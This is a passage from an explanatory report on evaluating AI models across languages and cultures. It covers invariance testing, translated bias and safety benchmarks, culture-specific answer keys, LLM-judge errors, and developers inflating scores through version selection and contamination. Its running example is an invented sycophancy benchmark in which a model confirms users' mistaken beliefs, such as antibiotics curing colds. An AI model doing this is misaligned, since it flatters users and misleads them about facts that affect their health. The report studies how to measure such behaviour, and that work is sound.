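Here x could be a model's endorsement rate on medical beliefs. ξ is the model's underlying tendency and ε is random error. The *loading* λ is how much the score rises when the tendency rises by one unit, and the *intercept* τ is the score to expect from a model with an average tendency (ξ = 0). *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of the European Social Survey, sets out three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

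| Level | What is equal in each language | What a reviewer can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: the same items measure the same traits | The structure only, not the scores |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | Differences between models, and relations with other measures |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Average levels in different languages |

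Suppose λ is 4 in both languages, but τ is 10 in English and 15 in Hindi. A model with an average tendency scores 10% in English and 15% in Hindi, although its tendency is the same in both. A model whose tendency is one unit higher scores 14% and 19%. The gap between the models is 4 points in both languages, so a reviewer can compare gaps but cannot conclude that either model is more sycophantic in Hindi. If λ were 2 in Hindi, the gap there would shrink to 2 points, and the reviewer could not compare gaps either.

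The level of invariance a developer needs therefore depends on the claim. "A is less sycophantic than B in Hindi" requires a valid Hindi test but no invariance, because it does not compare languages. "A's lead over B is larger in Hindi than in English" requires equal loadings in both languages. "A is more sycophantic in Hindi than in English" requires equal intercepts as well.

To test for these levels, an analyst fits the model to all the languages together, first with separate loadings and intercepts for each language, then with equal loadings, then with equal loadings and intercepts. A level holds if the added restriction hardly worsens the fit. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a children's dental questionnaire, allows changes of up to 0.010 in CFI and 0.015 in RMSEA, two common indices of fit. It adds that experts do not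 agree on the best indices or limits, so a reviewer should ask whether the analyst chose them before seeing the results.

### Finding the items that shifted

A failure at the scalar level indicates *differential item functioning* (DIF), according to *The latent structure of depressive symptoms*, a study of patients with psychotic illness. An item shows DIF if responses to it differ between two languages after the analyst has allowed for the overall difference between them. The next step is to identify which items show DIF.

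A shift in one item is hard to separate from the overall difference between languages. If every problem in a mathematics test is harder for models in Swahili, the models may just be worse at Swahili. Analysts therefore choose *anchor items*, which they assume work the same way in both languages, and measure the other items against them.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this method to two benchmarks of ability. They used all 250 grade-school mathematics problems from MGSM in 11 languages, and 400 questions from Global MMLU, a test of knowledge, in seven. They ran about 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and estimated each item's difficulty in each language with the one-parameter IRT model. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. On MGSM, this gave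 63 anchors and left 187 items to test.

Take a problem with a difficulty of 0 in English and 1.64 in Swahili, measured in logits (the log-odds scale of the IRT model). If the anchors became harder by 0.50 on average, the problem's own shift is 1.64 − 0.50 = 1.14 logits. A model that had a 50% chance of solving it before the shift now has a chance of

1/(1 + e^1.14) = 24%.

This case is typical, since the average size of the shift on MGSM was 1.14 logits, counting shifts in either direction. Dhar and colleagues found a statistically significant shift relative to English in 48.3% of the tested items on MGSM and 31.8% on Global MMLU. Shifted items were most common in the languages least like English. On Global MMLU, the share was between 21% and 27% for Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese, but 69% for Swahili. Without Swahili, the Global MMLU average would be 24%.

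These percentages leave out the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues had selected for their stability. The 48.3% is about 90 problems, or 36% of the whole MGSM test. The researchers' results also contradict the one-parameter model's assumption that all items respond equally sharply to ability. When they estimated this sharpness for each item, the estimates correlated at only about .10 between languages, compared with .61 between two halves of the models in the same language. Some of the apparent shifts in difficulty may therefore be differences in sharpness, which corresponds roughly to the loading in factor analysis.

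A total score can still be useful when many items have shifted. Ercikan and colleagues note that differences in individual items often have no visible effect on the whole test, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel. Dhar and colleagues selected half the items using one language and used them to rank models in another. For models left out of the selection, this ranking correlated with the full-test ranking at .949 for MGSM and .877 for Global MMLU. So a translated benchmark may rank models well but still be a poor guide to whether a given model does better in Hindi or English.

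Both benchmarks test ability, so the percentages do not carry over to sycophancy. The results also do not settle whether conversations, which depend on tone, would shift more than arithmetic. The mathematics test had more shifted items than the knowledge test. Within Global MMLU, science and mathematics questions had the most shifted items (45.1%) and humanities questions the fewest (23.5%), even though difficulty rankings agreed better across languages for scientific subjects.

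The method carries over, and shifts of this size would matter for behaviour too. If A endorses a belief 12% of the time, a shift of 1.14 logits would lower that to 4% or raise it to 30%.

Anchors cannot reveal a fault that affects every item equally. If the judge's false alarms in Hindi were spread evenly over the 400 conversations, the anchors would shift along with the rest, and the analyst would mistake the shift for a real difference in behaviour. The analyst can detect such a fault only with human labels in each language. Choosing anchors because their statistics are stable does not help. Ercikan and colleagues suggest choosing anchors that people in all the groups recognise as measuring the construct and that together represent the content of the whole test.

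### Repairing or removing items

Suppose the item-level test flags 60 of the 400 Hindi conversations:

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 conversations | 48 (12%) | 68 (17%) |
| The 60 flagged conversations | 8 | 30 |
| The other 340 | 40 (11.8%) | 38 (11.2%) |

The whole rise comes from the flagged conversations, but that alone doesn't justify deleting them. If the translators made those users more insistent, the makers should correct the wording and run the conversations again. If speakers of both languages find no fault with the translation, A may really be more sycophantic on those subjects in Hindi, and deleting the conversations would hide that finding. Deleting them can also narrow the test, for instance if most of them are about medicine.

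Statistics show which items shifted, but not why. Ercikan and colleagues recommend combining the statistical results with expert review, and report that think-aloud interviews with test-takers have helped confirm causes. They also advise looking at the size of a shift rather than its statistical significance, because in a large sample even trivial shifts are significant.

PISA seldom deletes an item. The OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* explains that when an item does not fit in one country, analysts estimate separate parameters for it there. The item still contributes to that country's score but no longer helps to link that score to other countries' scores. In the 2022 mathematics test, 115 of 125 country-and-language groups kept the common parameters for more than 85% of items. In Viet Nam's reading test, about 40% of items needed their own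 parameters. This made the link to the international scale too weak, so the OECD published the results with a warning.

By comparison, the significant shifts in the Swahili and Telugu versions of MGSM affect about 118 of the 250 problems, or 47%. PISA uses a different criterion for misfit, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they give reason to doubt comparisons between scores in those languages and in English.

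### The noise floor

Kumar's study of bias scores starts from the averages that most audits report. The ten models had 7 to 11 billion parameters, and the eight languages included English. If p and q are the average log-probabilities per token that a model gives to the stereotyped and the counter-stereotyped sentence, its score on an item is

S = e^p/(e^p + e^q).

A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means a preference for the stereotype. The English average was 0.536. The average was lower in all 70 combinations of a model and another language.

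Kumar reworded the English items to find out how much of this came from changing the words rather than the language. A program translated each item into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and the models scored the results. Kumar calls the average gap between the original and reworded English the *noise floor*.

The floor is above zero even if rewording has no overall effect, because a gap is an absolute value. Suppose the changes in individual items average zero in the long run and have a standard deviation of σ. The mean of n such changes then varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ/√n. The average absolute value of a normally distributed quantity is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected gap is

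σ√(2/(πn)).

With σ = 0.20 and n = 360, this is 0.008. The drop for Spanish (0.007) was no larger than that. The drops were 0.017 to 0.020 for French, Chinese and Arabic, and 0.026 to 0.030 for Korean, Swahili and Hindi.

The same calculation works for the sycophancy benchmark. If rewording the English conversations changed A's verdict in 10% of them, equally often in each direction, σ would be √0.10, or 0.32. The floor for 400 conversations would be about 1.3 points. A rise from 12% to 17% is almost four times that, so wording alone probably doesn't explain it.

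The floor is only a point of comparison, and a significance test is needed to judge whether a particular gap is real. Kumar compared each translated item with its English original and found that 28 of the 70 drops were significant after correction for multiple tests, while none of the 30 comparisons with reworded English were significant.

Kumar also checked whether the test could detect real shifts, by adding shifts of known size to the reworded English data. It detected 94% of shifts of 0.06 but only 19% of shifts of 0.02. A nonsignificant result for a small gap is therefore weak evidence that scores are the same in two languages. Detecting a gap of 0.02 reliably would take about 850 items.

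### Why a lower average may not mean less bias

The drops for Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could explain, but they do not show that models are less biased in those languages. Suppose a model scores 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.35 on four English items, and 0.65, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.35 on the Hindi versions. Its average falls from 0.575 to 0.50, which looks neutral, but its preference on every item is as strong as before and has changed direction only on the second.

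Kumar found that items scored an average of 0.12 away from 0.5 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 away in most other languages. The average was lower in Hindi, at 0.08, apparently because its longer sentences dilute the effect of a single word. An item's English score was a poor guide to its score after translation. The two correlated at only 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the English score and the score after rewording.

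Poor translation explains little of this. Among the translations that fully preserved the contrast, the correlation was still only 0.27, and the drop beyond rewording was 0.018 instead of 0.020. The scores in the other languages were not just noise either. When another language model reworded the Hindi and Spanish items within the same language, the old and new scores correlated at 0.84 and 0.82. This was an easier test than translation, because the rewordings kept the contrasting words and stayed close to the original text, whereas translation changes every word.

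The models may have different stereotypes in Hindi, or the translated items may express something different from the English ones. Kumar's data cannot distinguish these explanations, since every model received the same translations. Items written by Hindi speakers would help, though the writers would have to decide which answers count as biased in that culture. Kumar's average scores also leave out one possible improvement, because they compare only the two group answers. In the items from BBQ, the correct answer is "unknown", and models preferred it in 4% of the English items but 6% to 21% of the translated ones.

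Audits should therefore report how closely item scores match across languages, as well as the averages. For model A, a reviewer can count how many of the 48 beliefs it endorsed in English are among the 68 it endorsed in Hindi. About eight would overlap by chance. If the count is close to eight, the English results are almost no help in predicting which mistakes A will confirm for Hindi speakers, even if the two percentages are similar.

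### Few models, many of them related

Educational researchers developed these methods for large random samples from a known population. In the 2022 test, the sample in Iceland alone was about 3,400 pupils, based on the OECD's figures for a technical fault. Dhar and colleagues used about 100 models, and Kumar used ten. Nobody has defined a population of language models to sample from, and many models are modified versions of the same few originals.

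A small group of related models makes results look more certain than they are. With 102 independent models that each have a 50% chance on an item, the standard error of its difficulty is 1/√(102 × 0.25), or 0.20 logits. The standard error of the difference between two languages is about 0.28, so a shift of 0.55 is significant before correction for multiple tests. If the models were so similar that they provided only as much information as 25 independent ones, the shift would have to be 1.1 logits. Many of the items that Dhar and colleagues flagged might then not reach significance.

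They did check that random halves of their models gave similar estimates. But each half probably contained relatives of the models in the other, so the check does not show that a different set of models would give similar estimates. Dividing the models by family would be a harder test. Leading models could also give different results. A model that solves every problem in both languages provides no information about which problems became harder.

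Mixing very different models can also make DIF tests less accurate. Ercikan and colleagues cite a simulation in which accuracy fell as the people within a group became more varied. Some models were trained on a lot of Swahili and others on very little, so an item may shift for one kind but not the other.

Kumar's results show how little extra models can add. The changes that two models showed on the same items correlated at about 0.44 on average. If k models correlate at r, they reduce the error from the choice of items only as much as

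k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones would. For ten models this is 2.0, and for a thousand it would be about 2.3. More items would help much more. Kumar therefore averaged the ten models' changes on each item and treated the items, not the models, as the independent observations. By this stricter test, Hindi, Swahili and Korean still dropped clearly further than reworded English. Arabic, Chinese and French did so only marginally, and Spanish did not.

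A reviewer who has only models A and B cannot estimate loadings or difficulties. But a model, unlike a pupil, can take the same test in both languages many times without remembering it. The reviewer can collect 20 replies from A to each conversation in English and 20 in Hindi, and compare each conversation with its translation. If A endorses a belief once in English and 12 times in Hindi, someone who speaks both languages should read both versions. The comparison requires no assumptions about other models, but its results apply only to A, so the reviewer has to repeat it for B.

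## Deciding right answers across cultures

Suppose the English and Hindi versions of the sycophancy benchmark work alike, with accurate translations and no shifted items. In one conversation, a seventy-year-old man writes that he has always given his grandchildren antibiotics for colds. Model A replies that he is wrong and that antibiotics do nothing against colds. Some readers will call this honest, but others will call it rude because they would never openly contradict an elder. A softer reply might mention that doctors now reserve antibiotics for bacterial infections, and suggest rest and fluids. Readers used to indirect speech may take that as a clear correction, but others may think the model let the mistake pass.

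A reviewer has to answer separately whether a translated benchmark works the same way in both languages and whether the same reply is good conduct in both places. Checks for measurement invariance address the first question. The second concerns the scoring key, which can be based on one country's manners even when the benchmark passes every check.

### One standard in ten languages

The simplest design uses the same items and the same answer key everywhere. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind by an international network of government AI institutes. The tests ran until about February 2025, and the Korea AI Safety Institute lists them as the second of three joint rounds. The institutes took up to 699 English prompts on five harms: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property breaches, and jailbreaking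 (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). They translated all or some of these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and gave them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. An LLM judge marked the replies, and people at the institutes then checked its verdicts.

On average, the human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, by at most 10 to 15 points. Such comparisons are possible because the key was the same throughout. Using a common key also saves work, since its makers write it only once.

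But a shared answer key can be wrong in some places. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotator was assessing replies for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so a helpful answer broke no law. The right answer depended on the country, which the prompt's language did not indicate.

Politeness norms are harder to look up than copyright terms. The institutes noticed that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejection, which would seem impolite. In one case similar to the sycophancy benchmark, a prompt raised the idea of denying girls an education. The English reply strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi reply said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly. Both replies were acceptable under the guidelines, but the Farsi annotator worried that the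 Farsi reply could reinforce the belief.

### LLM judges and indirect replies

LLM judges can also misclassify indirect replies. In Farsi, the judge missed even explicit refusals unless they came at the beginning. A sycophancy judge with the same flaw would count a polite reply as an endorsement if the correction came in the middle.

In six of the ten languages, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of verdicts: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). These figures seem to include disagreements about what counts as a refusal, because the French annotators agreed with the judge on acceptability 97% of the time.

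The Japanese team published its counts for 400 replies from each model. People found 81 unacceptable replies from one model and 30 from the other, of which the judge flagged 41 and 11. All of the judge's errors were unacceptable replies that it passed, since it never flagged a reply that people accepted. It therefore put the rates of unacceptable replies at 10% and 3%, compared with 20% and 7.5% in the human counts. Across languages, the most common error was to pass a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

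The true disagreement may be larger, because the Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts while making their own. Most languages also had few annotators. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and one sometimes reversed earlier decisions. Both models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

### Labelling the questions that depend on culture

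Benchmark developers can keep a common test but mark the items whose answers depend on a particular culture. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Global MMLU* for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They drew 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. At least three of their 200 annotators read each question and recorded whether answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect.

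By majority vote, annotators judged that 792 of the MMLU questions they reviewed (28%) required knowledge specific to a culture or region. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and North America and Europe for 84.9% of the region labels. Annotators disagreed most about the Moral Scenarios subject, whose instructions ask for judgements by "moral standards in the US". Translating those questions into Hindi would still test knowledge of American morals.

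Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the culturally sensitive questions, on the 2,058 neutral ones and on all 2,850. On average, 5.7 models per language ranked differently on the sensitive questions than on the full set, compared with 3.4 on the neutral questions. The researchers conclude that cultural sensitivity significantly affects rankings.

The comparison is unfair, however, because the neutral questions make up most of the full set. If S is a model's score on the sensitive questions and N its score on the neutral ones, its full score is

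F = 0.28S + 0.72N.

It follows that S − F = 0.72(S − N) and N − F = −0.28(S − N), so the sensitive score is 2.6 times as far from the full score as the neutral score is, whatever the questions are about. A random set of 792 questions would also have changed the ranking more than the other 2,058. A smaller version with 200 questions of each kind provides better evidence, and Singh and colleagues still found rankings less stable on its sensitive half. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), nine audio models also gave less consistent answers to the sensitive questions.

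Labels of this kind would suit the sycophancy benchmark. Antibiotics do not cure colds in any country, but a belief about inheritance law or wedding gifts may be wrong in one country and correct in another. A language model can produce a shortlist of such items, which people should then check. For *MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, GPT-4o flagged significantly more items as culturally sensitive than human experts did, but the experts were much more likely to flag an item if GPT-4o had also flagged it.

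### Rebuilding a test for one country

Labels identify unsuitable items but do not replace them. In *KoBBQ*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) rebuilt BBQ, the American benchmark of social bias, for South Korea. BBQ consists of templates, short scenes in which the names of social groups can be swapped. Four Korean researchers sorted the original templates and discarded 48 that did not fit Korean society, such as one about American families' obsession with guns. In 42 others, the stereotype existed in Korea but applied to different groups, so they changed the groups. A further 107 needed only careful translation, such as replacing Walmart with the supermarket E-Mart. The researchers also wrote 119 new templates, many on subjects that BBQ lacks, such as a person's home region or educational background. The final benchmark has 268 templates.

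To check which stereotypes Koreans hold, the researchers put each survey question to 100 members of the public, balanced by age and gender, and dropped a stereotype if more than half said that it did not exist. This and their other checks reduced 334 candidate templates to 268. Political stereotypes had the lowest share kept, at 11 of 28, although Koreans had written all of them. Local authors can therefore misjudge their own society, and a reviewer should ask whether anyone else checked their items.

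To see what the rebuilding achieved, Jin and colleagues tested six models on the templates shared by KoBBQ and a machine translation of BBQ. Where a scene does not reveal the answer, the bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. On the 107 templates that needed only translation, all six models had higher bias scores in KoBBQ than in the machine translation. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 0.183 in KoBBQ and 0.120 in the machine translation. Where the scene does reveal the answer, GPT-4 was right 95% of the time in KoBBQ and 86% in the machine translation. The models apparently understood the machine-translated text less well, which could have hidden some of their bias. The models date from 2023, so the size of the effect may have changed.

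KoBBQ changed the stereotypes but kept the rule that "unknown" is the right answer when the scene doesn't give enough information to answer. A benchmark can therefore use local content and still apply a universal rule about what counts as a good reply.

### Local standards and what they cost

Other benchmarks judge answers by local standards. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,448 prompts that teams in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan wrote for their own countries. Each prompt combines a short text with a picture, such as "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. The gift is harmless, but encouraging it is culturally inappropriate because in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost like the phrase for attending a funeral. Carrying an e-cigarette into Singapore, by contrast, is illegal.

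Three local raters scored each reply in a sample for safety and, separately, for cultural appropriateness. An LLM judge did the same for more replies. It rated none of one model's replies to English prompts from Pakistan as unsafe but 41% as culturally inappropriate, a difference that a single combined score would hide. However, that percentage implies a sample of only about 17 replies. The judge is also weak, missing 61% to 68% of the violations that people had found in replies from models with few violations.

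Locally written prompts suit the people who will use the system, but they make results hard to compare across countries. Fewer than 1% of the prompts in *Pluralis* appear in more than one country's set. If a model does worse in Korea than in India, the Korean prompts may be harder, and there are too few shared prompts to find out. Parrish and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using fixed phrases such as "Should I...?", which made the prompts less natural. The Korean and Taiwanese teams then added other phrasings that they thought would work better, but this made their sets harder to compare with the others.

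One compromise is to combine a shared core with local items, as KoBBQ in effect does. The sycophancy benchmark could keep 300 conversations about facts that hold everywhere and add 100 written separately in each country. Only the core could be used to compare countries. Scores on each part would be less precise. At a rate of 12%, the standard error rises from 1.6 points to 1.9 for the 300 core conversations and 3.2 for the 100 local ones. Someone must also decide what belongs in the core, and that decision can favour one culture as easily as a single answer key can.

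### How far raters differ between countries

The case for local standards is stronger if people in different countries judge the same reply differently. An early study, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), found significant differences between regions in how raters judged the safety of chatbot conversations. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) looked for similar evidence in existing datasets. Its search returned 1,062 candidate records but led to only eight datasets that included both the raters' demographic details and their countries. The datasets vary widely. In one, 119 people from the United States and India rated 990 chatbot conversations, with about 52 raters for each conversation. In another, about 4,300 people from more than ten countries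 rated 4,600 texts for offensiveness.

The researchers grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and fitted a multilevel model:

H = β₀ + β_C + u + v + ε.

Here H is one person's rating of one item, β₀ is the baseline, β_C is the effect of the rater's cultural zone, u is how strict that rater is in general, v is how harmful raters in general find the item, and ε is random error. Adding cultural zone to the model improved the fit significantly in six of the eight datasets.

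Knowing a rater's zone reduced the variance in general strictness by only about 5% on average, about as much as knowing the rater's age, gender and ethnicity. Most of the variation was between people from the same zone. Averages can still hide disagreement about particular items, and the researchers estimate that annotation that ignored culture would label as safe roughly 10% of items that people with some set of cultural values consider unsafe. They also found that language models could not reliably stand in for raters from different cultures, although fine-tuned models could help identify the items on which cultures disagree.

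Agreement among raters within a country also varies. Krippendorff's alpha in *Pluralis* was above 0.91 for Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 for India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. The language may not be the cause, because hired raters marked the English prompts and nine of the paper's co-authors marked the Korean ones. The Singapore raters came from Malay and Tamil groups but no Chinese group, so their high agreement does not represent the whole country. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which also has separate items for each country, two native speakers per country rated each item's cultural sensitivity, with an average weighted kappa of only 0.50.

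### Whether honesty should vary

Branford and Kraft object to single answer keys on moral grounds. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used "cultural imperialism" to mean making a dominant group's experience the norm for everyone. They argue that a popular benchmark does this by turning its makers' choices into a seemingly neutral standard of right and wrong, which developers then train their models to meet. Their example is Perspective API, an automatic scorer of toxic language that many researchers adopted as the measure of toxicity despite its biases. Adding items from other cultures would not satisfy Branford and Kraft, because the existing format would still determine which differences count. They want evaluators to accept that standards of desirable behaviour are specific to a place and time.

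The opposing view is that some standards should hold everywhere. Antibiotics are useless against a cold in both Seoul and London, and telling a patient otherwise is equally harmful in either city. A local standard can also protect the powerful. If custom discourages people from contradicting their elders, a model that follows custom will leave elders' mistakes uncorrected, including mistakes about what girls should be allowed to learn. The girls may object to this even if most people in their country approve.

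Branford and Kraft show how an answer key can spread its makers' norms, but where a norm comes from does not determine whether it is good. Their argument is theoretical and includes no data on how different communities judge replies. They also concede that science needs some shared standards. Defenders of a universal rule have to say what honesty requires, and they could easily mistake their own bluntness for honesty.

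Much of the dispute disappears if the answer key separates what a reply conveys from how it conveys it. The key can require in every culture that a reply not leave the user believing a falsehood, while allowing the directness of the correction to vary. A reviewer can then test whether an indirect correction works by showing the reply to local readers and asking them what it implies about antibiotics and colds. If they understand that antibiotics do not help, the reply was honest by the common rule, however gentle it was.

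Some remaining disagreements are about honesty itself, such as whether a model should help a family hide a grave diagnosis from a grandmother. Benchmark makers should leave such cases out of the shared core or report the results separately for each country.

### Reporting disagreement

Suppose a reviewer shows all 400 English replies from each model to 11 raters in country P and 11 in country Q, all fluent in English so that translation cannot cause the differences. Each rater accepts or rejects each reply, and the majority in each country decides:

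| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries reject | 30 (7.5%) | 60 (15%) |
| Only P rejects | 10 (2.5%) | 10 (2.5%) |
| Only Q rejects | 70 (17.5%) | 10 (2.5%) |
| Both accept | 290 (72.5%) | 320 (80%) |
| Total rejected in P | 40 (10%) | 70 (17.5%) |
| Total rejected in Q | 100 (25%) | 70 (17.5%) |

Model A does better in country P and model B does better in country Q, each by 7.5 points, which is more than 2.5 standard errors. The average over the two countries doesn't show these differences, because both models have an average rejection rate of 17.5%.

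Pooling the raters would be worse than averaging if one country supplied most of them. With 33 raters in P and 11 in Q, rejecting a reply would take 23 of the 44 votes, so even if everyone in Q rejected it, 12 people in P would have to do the same. Most of the 70 replies that only Q rejects would probably pass, and readers could not tell from the published score that anyone had objected.

Some of the disagreement could be chance, because two groups from the same country would also differ on borderline replies. The reviewer can estimate how much by randomly dividing the 22 raters into two groups many times and counting the split verdicts each time. If random groups typically split on 25 of A's replies and hardly ever on more than 35, the 80 splits between P and Q reflect a difference between the countries. The reviewer should also publish the votes within each country, since a 6–5 majority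 is much weaker evidence of a national norm than a unanimous verdict.

To find out what the raters objected to, the reviewer next asks them whether each reply confirms the user's mistaken belief. Suppose raters in both countries say yes for the replies that both countries rejected, 30 from A and 60 from B. They say no for the 70 replies from A that only Q rejected, because in those A corrected the user, but too bluntly for Q. The ten replies from A that only P rejected contain a polite correction that readers in Q notice and readers in P miss. A then confirms the mistake in 40 replies for readers in P and 30 for readers in Q. B confirms it in at least 60 for readers in either country, even if the countries split over its other replies only because of tone.

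In both countries, these results support the developer's claim that A is less sycophantic. But a customer in Q still has good reason to choose B, or to instruct A to correct people more gently and then retest it.

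## Detecting scores inflated by developers

A developer can lower a model's sycophancy score without making the model less sycophantic. The 400 conversations in the invented benchmark are public and customers compare the results, so model A's developer had the means and a motive to prepare A for the test. A reviewer needs to know how much any such preparation lowered A's score of 12%.

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

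A target doesn't always spoil the measure. A's developer might read the 48 failures, notice that A gives in to users who sound upset, and train it on a wide range of such conversations. The score then improves because A has improved. Other methods improve the score more than the behaviour:

| Method | What A's developer might do | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on look-alike items | Train A on thousands of short chats about other mistaken beliefs | New items in a different form |
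| Contamination | Train A on the 400 conversations themselves | New items in the same form |
| Testing many variants | Test 30 versions of A and release the one with the best score | New items, and a count of the versions |
| Selective publication | Run five sycophancy tests and publish the one that A wins | A full list of results |

Developers can inflate scores without intending to cheat. They collect training text from the web, where benchmark items also end up, and they normally build several versions of a model and keep the best.

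Selective publication can mislead even when every test is sound. If A and B were equally sycophantic, A would still score better than B on at least one of five independent tests 97% of the time. Developers can also publish results that others cannot check. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of an internal programming test on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for its competitors' models and no details of what the test contains.

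### The best of many versions

Suppose the developer builds ten versions of A, each with a true endorsement rate of 14%. On 400 conversations, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Part of the luck comes from the choice of conversations and affects every version alike, so only the rest can separate them. If the versions' results correlate at 0.5 across conversations, the best score will on average be

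14 − 1.54 × 1.7 × √(1 − 0.5) = 12.1%.

The 1.54 is the average distance, in standard errors, between the best of ten random draws and their mean. The developer could truthfully report 12%, but the chosen version would score about 14% on new conversations.

Singh and colleagues looked for this practice on Chatbot Arena, the site where visitors vote on pairs of replies. The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, under which a model with score R₁ beats one with score R₂ with probability

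P = 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. The researchers combined several datasets covering two million votes and 243 models. They found that some companies were testing many versions privately, while the site published only the scores of the models they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

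To estimate the benefit, the researchers simulated a company that keeps its highest-scoring version. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

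In its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, points out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and that the size of the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. The operators estimate that the best of 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. They add that any company may test privately, as capacity allows. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena also promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes.

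The operators are right that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. But a company that can choose among versions benefits from this noise. With a standard error of 11, keeping the higher-scoring of two identical copies gains about 6 points, and keeping the highest-scoring of 50 gains about 24. The operators' figure of 11 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5. Both sides' numbers are therefore compatible with a real but modest advantage, much smaller than 100 points.

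On Chatbot Arena, new votes gradually correct a score inflated by luck. On a fixed benchmark such as the 400 conversations, the published score stays inflated until someone writes new items.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, argues that the simulation also fails to distinguish lucky versions from better ones, and that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair point if the votes measure what customers want. The Llama 4 release shows how votes can differ from what customers want. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, the operators said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. They then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard. Willison also objected that the operators' first response to the paper did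 not address the unpublished scores. He argues that hiding these scores encourages companies to game the ranking and deprives everyone else of useful information.

For the sycophancy benchmark, the reviewer should ask A's developer how many versions it tested on the 400 conversations, what each scored, and whether the version on sale is the one that scored 12%.

### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in August 2024, was a standard test of AI programming until OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. It consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. A model must repair the code from a description of the fault, and tests it cannot see then check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark.

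One reason was faulty marking. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't ask for. The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI picked because o3 struggled with them, but the 82 faulty problems still make up 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve from their descriptions, no model without inside knowledge could score above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

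The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so the company investigated whether models had seen the answers. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each problem and up to 15 turns to elicit them from three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A judge model rated how much each model revealed, and another check excluded cases in which GPT-5 had revealed too much itself. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

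These results show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI says that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but does not say how much more likely. Some of what the models knew was also ordinary programming knowledge. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled a feature from a popular program's release notes, as an experienced programmer might. OpenAI's published evidence therefore does not fully support its conclusion that rising scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real programming.

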